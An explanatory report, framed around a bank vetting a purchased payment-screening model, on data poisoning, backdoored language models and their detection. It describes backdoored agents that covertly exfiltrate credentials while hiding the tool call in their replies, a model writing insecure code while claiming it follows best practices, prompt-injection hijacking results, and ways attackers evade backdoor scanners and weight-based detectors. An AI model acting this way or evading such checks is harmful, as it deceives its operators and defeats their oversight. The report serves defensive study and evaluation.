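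The results may differ because the studies implanted different behaviours and used different later training. Souly and colleagues targeted that training at the behaviour they had implanted, which a developer can do only after guessing what the behaviour is. Graf and colleagues implanted a general preference with no trigger, so ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data could gradually remove it. Hu and colleagues used clean data unrelated to their trigger. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying one factor at a time. The vendor's fine-tuning on ordinary payments looks most like the training Hu and colleagues used, so the bank should not count on it to remove a backdoor from the base model.

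The vendor also cannot rely on adding more clean examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. According to its subtitle, dilution can strengthen the poison's effect. The unwanted behaviour, again answering in German, appeared when the clean examples were number sequences. It became rarer when the researchers mixed in general instructions, and disappeared when the clean examples were all instructions. The amount of clean data is therefore a poor guide to safety unless you also know what is in it.

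### Getting poisoned text into the training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, as did Hu and colleagues. An attacker on the web would have to get text onto pages that a developer collects, and then past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of doing so with comments posted on other people's websites.

They looked for comment sections on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found them on 3.4% of pages. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the processing steps behind an open dataset, Dolma 3. Of the planted comments, 71.9% were still there after software had extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds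 is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they posted nothing on live sites, and their estimate leaves out any spam protection that isn't visible in the archived pages. It also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use different ones. Using the same method, they found that placing text in online adverts would fail, because the archive does not store their content.

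Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the poisoned claims about companies. So the gibberish behaviour in the best-known experiment is among the easiest to prevent this way. Hu and colleagues' poison might survive better, since their more effective version was ordinary prose with no odd format for a filter to catch. But they added it to an already filtered dataset, so they did not test whether it would survive filtering.

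The bank's data broker faces none of this. It delivers records directly to the vendor, who expects to train on them. In the fine-tuning experiments, a successful attack took between a few dozen and a thousand examples, and a broker could easily hide that many in a file of several million payments. Nobody has measured how many it would take to corrupt a payment-screening model, which learns from tables of transactions rather than prose.

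### Weights that somebody has already corrupted

An attacker who publishes the model can train a backdoor into it directly, without having to sneak anything past a developer. The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (2017), by Gu and colleagues. One of their image classifiers read US street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave under a chosen condition, for instance by writing code with security holes. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard later training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first.

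*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that use tools. A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as look up a file or run a command. If the bank's analysts used a SilentCall model to fetch customer records, it would fetch the right record, give the analyst a correct answer, and in the same step send the bank's login details to an outsider.

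The researchers started from two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks, and made two copies of each. The copies were identical, including the assistant's reply to the user, except that one had the trigger in its context and an extra, malicious tool call.

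After fine-tuning, the models made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and on at most 0.6% without it. When the models ran at their most predictable setting, none of their replies mentioned the call. An unmodified model shown the same call mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The fine-tuned models learned not to mention the call from poisoned examples in which no reply mentioned it, even though Pallakonda and colleagues never rewarded silence.

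A buyer would have learned little about the poisoning from test scores alone. The poisoned models chose the right legitimate tool call as often as a cleanly fine-tuned model did. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original model, while the smaller ones averaged about six points below it.

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it commonly did from about 1,000. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, far less than in the earlier experiments. Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Four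 runs on identical data ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, and the training statistics showed no sign of the difference. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models also made the malicious call on ordinary requests, where somebody would soon notice it.

### How SilentCall's own tests caught it

This backdoor uses no cryptography, so the proofs about undetectable backdoors do not apply to it. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of finding it, and three worked.

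The most practical defence was to inspect each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call and passes the suspicious ones to a second language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justified them. This caught every malicious call among about 10,000, wrongly blocked 1.73% of the legitimate ones, and added an average of half a second per call. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but flagged 16% of legitimate ones, too many for everyday use. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because all the malicious calls were the same command in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that command in training, but how well it would detect a variety of others is unknown.

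A buyer with the weights can also run the model on ordinary requests with the randomness of its output turned up. At the highest setting, the poisoned models produced the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the cleanly trained models never produced it. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had written the command themselves.

The smaller poisoned model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far from the original as those of a cleanly trained one, and the larger model's about 1.5 times as far. To make this comparison, a defender has to train a clean model by the same recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate. Standard benchmarks for safety and truthfulness did not help detect the poisoning, because they average over ordinary use, where the poisoned models behave well.

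These results all come from one family of models, one trigger and one malicious command, but they suggest that the bank would do better to monitor an assistant's actions than to read the assistant's account of them.

### Clean weights in a corrupted package

A downloaded model usually comes with a wrapper, which is a program that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and with settings files, called metadata. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the wrapper and metadata but not the weights. In their scenario, an attacker takes a genuine model, changes these files and re-uploads the package to a public hub.

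"Conjunctive" means that the hidden behaviour starts only when the wrapper has a certain feature and the metadata has a matching value. The wrapper then edits the model's finished answer. Someone who checks either file alone sees nothing obviously wrong.

Arif and colleagues tested fifteen models, some open and some available only through a company's servers. They used harmless stand-ins for an attack, such as adding a notice or a disclaimer to the answer. In the five most recent models, the planted change was visible in 91% to 100% of outputs. Accuracy on most standard tasks hardly changed. For example, it fell from 91.3% to 90.8% on a test of classifying film reviews. Attempts to reorder recommendations showed up in only 17% of outputs, mainly because few answers contained a list to reorder.

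The breadth of these results is little evidence about the models, because the wrapper is ordinary program code that acts on finished text and would work about as well on text typed by a person. Both altered files are symbolic in Cesarano and Monperrus's terms, so an engineer who read them together could work out what they do. The tested version also needs a secret value on the running system, which the downloaded files do not contain. An attacker would therefore also need some control over the victim's configuration, which makes the attack harder than just uploading a package.

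The experiment is more useful as a warning that a signature protects only the files it covers. When the publisher signed the model but not the wrapper and metadata, the planted change still appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs. Arif and colleagues explain that signing the entire package blocks the attack by construction, provided that the publisher is honest and the buyer checks the signature. At the bank, none of the tests run on the model itself would detect a wrapper that changed "hold" to "release" for certain payments.

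Retrieved documents are another part of the operating environment. Hu and colleagues cite *AgentPoison* (2024), which attacked agents by tampering with their long-term memory or with the collection of documents they search. Later training cannot remove this poison because it is not in the weights, but deleting the document does, and that is much easier than retraining a model. Hu and colleagues note that such attacks require access to a part of the system that ordinary web users cannot reach. Strangers probably cannot tamper with the bank's sanctions index, but the firm that supplies the list could. If the system also searched the open web or read documents sent in by customers, strangers could plant poisoned text too.

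### Whether anyone would bother

In all of these experiments, the researchers already had the access an attacker would first have to get, and none of them stood to gain from a wrong decision. The results therefore don't show how likely anyone is to attempt such an attack.

The routes would suit different attackers. Someone who poisons web text has to wait months for a developer to collect it and train on it, cannot be sure which models will be trained on it, and has even less control over whether a particular bank uses one of them to screen payments. A fraudster who wants one transfer released this week would do better with a stolen password for the vendor's server, where changing a settings file or a line in the sanctions list takes effect at once. Poisoning pretraining text makes more sense for a patient attacker content to reach almost anyone, such as a government or a group that wants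 to influence many users at once. Publishing a corrupted model falls between the two. It costs little more than ordinary fine-tuning, but the publisher has to persuade people to download the model and then wait until one of them is a worthwhile target.

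## Experiments on detecting and removing hidden behaviour

Before the bank relies on a purchased model, it can search the model for a backdoor. It can search better if the vendor hands over the model's files instead of keeping them on its own servers, because most detection methods need the files. With them, the bank can run the model itself and record what happens inside at each step.

### The TrojAI programme

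IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years studying how much a defender can learn from a finished model. It announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, began work in 2020, and in 2022 added a second phase on removing backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

Research teams built the detectors, and separate teams from NIST and other laboratories tested them on models the research teams had not seen. The detectors received only the trained model, because an organisation that buys or downloads a model usually has no control over its training. The test models covered images, text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and cybersecurity. They also included large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

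One of the two approaches that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast, and it worked best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a trojan became too faint for it to detect.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a behaviour to an input that causes it. For the bank's screening model, a defender would search for a small alteration that makes the model release almost any payment, and would suspect a trigger if the alteration was unusually small. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

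Detectors did not transfer easily, and a team whose method worked on images had to do a lot of new work to adapt it to text. The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one, so finding a working trigger does not prove that someone planted it.

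According to Reese and colleagues, traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is so large and triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. The arithmetic supports this for a search that tries every possible trigger, since a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10^22 possible triggers of five tokens.

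The bank's model is easier to check in one respect, because a detector has only three answers to work back from (release, hold, or pass to an analyst). But payments would be another new domain, so a detector built for images or text would probably need rebuilding.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but not a clean copy, further training, or any guess about the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

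Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly, and in greater variety, than the clean examples in the same training set. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, to draw out varied text.

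Not all of this text comes from poisoned examples. The scanner therefore groups similar outputs, collects the strings of characters that recur across the largest group, and joins overlapping strings together. It cuts the results into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate in front of ordinary requests. It then looks for three signs:

- The model processes the candidate separately from the request. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The tokens of a real trigger draw on one another, while the tokens of the request mostly ignore them.
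- The output becomes more predictable, most obviously when the attacker has trained the model to give one fixed reply.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

The scanner combines the signs into one score and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. An approximate match is often enough, because backdoors tend to respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Another family of models was harder to set off this way.

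Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output. It works less well when the output varies, as when a model writes insecure code, and it may miss some other kinds of backdoor. The scanner could also have difficulty with the bank's model. "Release" is a fixed output, but it is also the normal answer to most payments, so a trigger might not change the model's answers much or make them much more predictable.

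### What a clean scan is worth

*Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, from AI News, reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from most of the models trained to write insecure code. This harder group apparently had only six models, since 47 were poisoned in total.

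Suppose that 1% of the models the bank might buy have a fixed-output backdoor, an invented figure. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored. The scanner catches about 88 of them and misses 12. If it never flags a clean model, all 9,900 clean ones pass too, so 12 of the 9,912 models that pass are backdoored. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability that a model has this kind of backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%.

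On the same figures, an alarm would prove that a model had a backdoor, but thirteen clean models are too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) of raising no false alarms on thirteen of them. At that rate, it would flag 1,980 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones, so an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor to only about 4%. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 1% with similar confidence, Microsoft would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

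An alarm comes with a list of candidate triggers, which the bank can test by adding each one to payments it knows are fraudulent and seeing whether the model releases them. If one works, the bank should reject the model whether the trigger is planted or natural, though only a planted one is a reason to stop trusting the vendor.

So far the attacker has taken no account of the scanner. Microsoft has published how it works, so an attacker could test each version of a backdoored model against it and release only one that passes. Suppose that attackers who do this produce models that the scanner cannot tell from clean ones. The bank's figures then depend on how many attackers take the trouble:

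| Share of attackers who evade the scanner | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan, if there are no false alarms | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm, if 20% of clean models raise one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 4.2% |
| Half | 0.56% | 2.7% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If every attacker evades the scanner, the bank learns nothing from the result. The 88% measures how well the scanner finds backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade it.

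### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a detector and then attacks it, showing that evasion can take very little effort. The detector subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and identifies which words the differences affect most, without ever running the suspect model.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k, the method computes

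σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖,

where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, x_k is the list of numbers by which that layer represents the token, and the bars mean the length of the result. Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar computes the same quantity for a handful of clean fine-tunes and uses

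z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the clean models' average and spread for that token. The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the layers it scans.

One of Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, in which case it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, which covered two families of models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

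Khilar then tested the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. One attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the detector scans and filled those layers with harmless changes. The detector found none of 16 such backdoors. When the changes were random noise, the attack had no drawback for the attacker, and all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. In a second attack, the attacker added the detector's formula to the training objective as a penalty. The detector then identified neither of the two triggers tested, although both backdoors worked every time and the models were as accurate as before.

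Some evidence of the trigger remained after the second attack. In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of a layer, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A method that reported one candidate for each part would have found the trigger, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Khilar did not measure how many more.

The subtraction also assumes the base model is clean. If the publisher had put the backdoor in the base model, it would be in both sets of weights and would largely cancel out. The method could help the bank check its vendor's fine-tuning, but not the model the vendor downloaded.

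### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, with those of a public model they assume to be clean. They first fine-tune the public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests until its activations resemble the suspect model's. These requests are very unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new requests and rank the requests by how much the two models' activations differ.

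One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of ten requests. Requests that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not meet the trigger condition, but on average the models differed on them by six standard deviations more than usual, so an auditor who had never heard of the backdoor would have known to investigate that topic.

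The method depends on the trigger having related topics. Across eight backdoored models, its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect order. Random shuffling scored between 0.16 and 0.31. The method scored lowest on a model that responded to one literal string, and a meaningless code in a payment's reference field would have no related topics either. The researchers had also asked for a few test groups close to the triggers, which an auditor could include only by luck or by using a very broad collection of requests. Even a clean model's ranking has groups at the top, so somebody has to judge whether the highest groups are evidence of a backdoor.

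Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. In one test, the backdoor responded to 48% of triggers instead of all of them and misfired on 8% of other inputs. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A fraudster might accept this weaker backdoor, since a trigger that works about half the time is still valuable if a held payment does her little harm. The researchers tested this attack on only one backdoor and call their analysis preliminary.

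### Removing what nobody has found

If the bank could routinely clean every model, finding the backdoors would matter less. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI's teams tried reduced the threat, but a defender could never be certain that nothing remained.

A detector's findings are also a poor guide to what must be changed to remove hidden behaviour. When Khilar restored every weight the detector had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. Some internal features indicated the trigger's presence almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch.

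In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor from a model without finding it first. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear as well. Huang and colleagues tried this on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter model, with hidden behaviours that included transferring money and changing a password.

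Planting the second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other experiments, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, worked much better, leaving the original backdoor working less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

The researchers knew this because they had planted the original backdoor and could test it. A bank that cleaned its model this way would not know whether the result was like the 35 successes or the five failures. Still, if the same success rate held for the bank's model, cleaning would cut a 1% risk to about 0.13%, roughly what a clean scan achieves. Scanning and cleaning together could cut it further, unless the backdoors that escape the scanner are also the ones that survive cleaning.

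Attackers can make cleaning harder by planting several backdoors at once. In that case, the first cleaning step erased only about 36% of them, but the second again removed most of the rest. Even after successful cleaning, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers. They did not test whether an attacker could use these traces to restore the backdoor with a little more training.

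### When the inspection tool is corrupted

*LLM Forensics* found its features with sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and then back into activations. The results depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two designs on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. One found a feature that was active only when the trigger was present, though on just a quarter of the triggered inputs, and the other failed almost completely.

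Researchers also publish autoencoders for others to download, so the publisher of an autoencoder is another supplier. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered the part of an autoencoder that translates features back into activations, but not the part that identifies features or the language model's weights. When they inserted the altered autoencoder into the running model, the programs the model wrote contained an unrequested but harmless line that printed a greeting.

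They tried this on three models, inserting the autoencoder at every layer in turn. The median success rate was 92% for Gemma and 88% for both Llama and Qwen. They also made a version that added the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At its best layer in Gemma, this version worked on nearly 99% of tasks and never added the line when the year was 2023. Four layers later, it mostly failed.

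Ordinary quality checks often missed the tampering. A standard measure of how well an autoencoder preserves the model's performance changed by about half a percentage point or less in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen it fell by as much as 16 points, which a careful user with the original for comparison might notice.

The attack works only while the autoencoder is part of the running model, as it is when engineers use one to steer the model's behaviour. If the bank used the autoencoder only to read a copy of the activations, this attack could not change any decision. A different attack might hide a backdoor by making the autoencoder report false features, but Ahlers and colleagues did not try to corrupt its output. Inserting even an untampered autoencoder into Llama cut the model's score on programming tasks from 68% to a median of 20%, so few people would want to use that combination in practice.

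### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion, Huang and colleagues used one of 8 billion, and Khilar's had at most half a billion. Frontier models, the most capable available, are generally much larger.

Methods that read only the weights seem least likely to carry over to larger models. Reese and colleagues found that they worked less well as models grew, and Khilar cites another detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The subtraction method might do better, but tests on much smaller models can't establish that.

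The case for Microsoft's scanner is stronger. It worked on models that differed in size by a factor of about fifty, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's size and how readily fragments of a trigger activated its backdoor. How the attacker planted the backdoor may matter more. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on one of their own 7-billion-parameter models and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their own method has a different problem with frontier models, because it needs a clean model that can imitate the suspect one, and there may be no public model that capable.

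The planted backdoors are also simpler than those a determined attacker might choose. Many of the triggers were short, literal phrases that researchers added by fine-tuning on a narrow task, whereas TrojAI warned about triggers based on abstract concepts and conversational context. Backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments suggested. So a clean result on a frontier model should lower the bank's suspicion by less than the 88% detection rate implies, though no experiment has measured how much less.

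The payment model may have only a few billion parameters, which is within the range these studies covered. In that case, its task would be a bigger concern than its size, because none of the studies involved tables of payments.

### When the model stays on the vendor's servers

Microsoft says its scanner does not work on a model that users can reach only through a company's servers. A hosted service does not normally reveal the model's attention patterns, and it usually adds the formatting markers itself, so the bank cannot easily start the model from the point where poisoned examples tend to leak. Khilar's method also needs access to the model's weights, and activation matching needs access to its activations.

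That leaves testing with ordinary inputs. Suppose the bank replays 300,000 past payments whose correct treatment it knows, and finds no unexplained wrong releases. It can then be about 95% confident that any hidden behaviour affects fewer than one in 100,000 payments like these. But the attacker chooses when to use the trigger, and if the trigger is a phrase that no honest customer writes, it would not appear in those 300,000 payments.

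Two findings slightly improve the bank's chance of detecting a backdoor. Fragments of a trigger are often enough to activate it, so a test does not need the exact phrase. Increasing the randomness of the output, which some hosted services let customers do, also sometimes exposed SilentCall's backdoor without the trigger. Neither finding helps against a backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature.

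Testing is harder still when the model works as an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger could be a particular tool's description, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window might therefore behave differently once the bank connects it to the payment system.

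The vendor could let an outside auditor scan the files. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. The bank would benefit from the better methods, but it would have to trust the vendor to run the same files the auditor scanned and not to replace them later.

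## Tests of released models whose suppliers are distrusted

In the backdoor experiments, the researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so they knew what a test should find, but nobody outside the supplier knows this for a model already on the market. Governments and security companies have tested several such models because they distrust the developers or the states that can give those developers orders. Suppose the bank discovers that its vendor built the payment model on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

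### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

The results on agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, matter most to the bank. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents built on leading US models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

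CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users themselves phrase a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. This mostly endangers other people, since the bank's analysts have no wish to misuse the model.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS.

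CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and in the announcement the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". But its later results have not all gone against the Chinese models. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in spring 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

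The hijacking result did not hold for every Chinese developer either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents in a simulated office, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and task, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2, which comes from the Beijing company Z.ai. The testers then used an automated system to devise new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models.

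The last comparison reflects how the models were run as well as differences between the models themselves. CAISI tested the American models through their makers' cloud services, with the additional filters that ordinary customers get. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as a company that downloaded them might. CAISI warns that the developers' own services might give different results. The bank would therefore learn more from testing attacks on its own installation than from reading the published scores.

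Some of the newer evaluations do not cover what a model might do to its owner, which is what the bank needs to know. CAISI's published tests of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered how well a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, could attack computer networks. A government needs that information to judge what the model could do in an attacker's hands.

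### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test for something closer to a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 could often write code as good as other leading models'. The company's researchers then added details that were irrelevant to the programming task but that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, such as a mention of Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement.

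*CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025) reports that these details raised the rate of vulnerable code by nearly 50%. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 100 programs were vulnerable without the political words, nearly 30 would be vulnerable with them. Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present* notes that CrowdStrike does not claim the words make every program vulnerable.

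In one example, R1 wrote code for handling payments. When its instructions included the political details, it wrote secret values directly into the program, read users' data by an insecure method and produced invalid PHP code. It also told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices, according to iITD's *CrowdStrike finds hidden vulnerabilities in the code that generates DeepSeek-R1*.

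CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI models. That is a reason to want someone else to replicate its results, which is feasible because R1's weights are public. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek's model also wrote code with more flaws, or refused outright, depending on the political or regional identity of the intended user. CrowdStrike ran that experiment too, so it is not independent confirmation.

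The bank could run a version of the test on its own model. It would take past payments whose correct treatment it knows, change only the recipient's name to that of a Tibetan charity, and count how many of the model's decisions change.

### Why the cause is harder to establish

R1's behaviour could come from a supplier's attempt to sabotage software for Tibetan users, but it could also arise without any such intent. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage "unlikely", according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. The company finds it more plausible that DeepSeek trained the model to comply with Chinese content rules, and that the model came to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. When training for one narrow purpose changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, researchers call the side effect emergent misalignment.

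The training text could also be responsible, if pages that mention the Uyghurs rarely contain good code. Or R1 may write worse code when a request contains distracting details. A tester can check this last explanation by adding equally irrelevant but non-political details. To separate the others properly, someone would have to retrain the model without the political training, or with different text, and see whether the flaws disappeared. Outsiders can try this on smaller models, but only DeepSeek could repeat its own training run.

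Political answers are just as hard to trace to a cause. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores are not comparable.) A developer would get this pattern by obeying content rules meant for Chinese users, or simply by training on a lot of Chinese web text, from which censors had already removed most other views.

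Ordinary weakness seems the most likely explanation for the hijacking results. Z.ai is subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, yet GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. The difference could come from how much effort each company put into this defence, or from improvements in methods during the nine months between the evaluations.

If R1 writes insecure code for certain customers, the bank should check the code or use another model, whatever the cause. The cause matters when the bank tries to predict what else the model might do. A supplier that sabotaged code on purpose has probably hidden other problems too. If the insecure code is an accidental side effect of content rules, it is much weaker evidence that the model would also mishandle payments.

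### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also labeled Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

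The two sides then disagreed about the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also told every federal agency to permanently stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received this label before.

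The government relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the designation under a defence procurement statute. She called the government's evidence "slim", found no meaningful threat to national security and described the designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

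On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority accepted that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it refused to answer, and that the company had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

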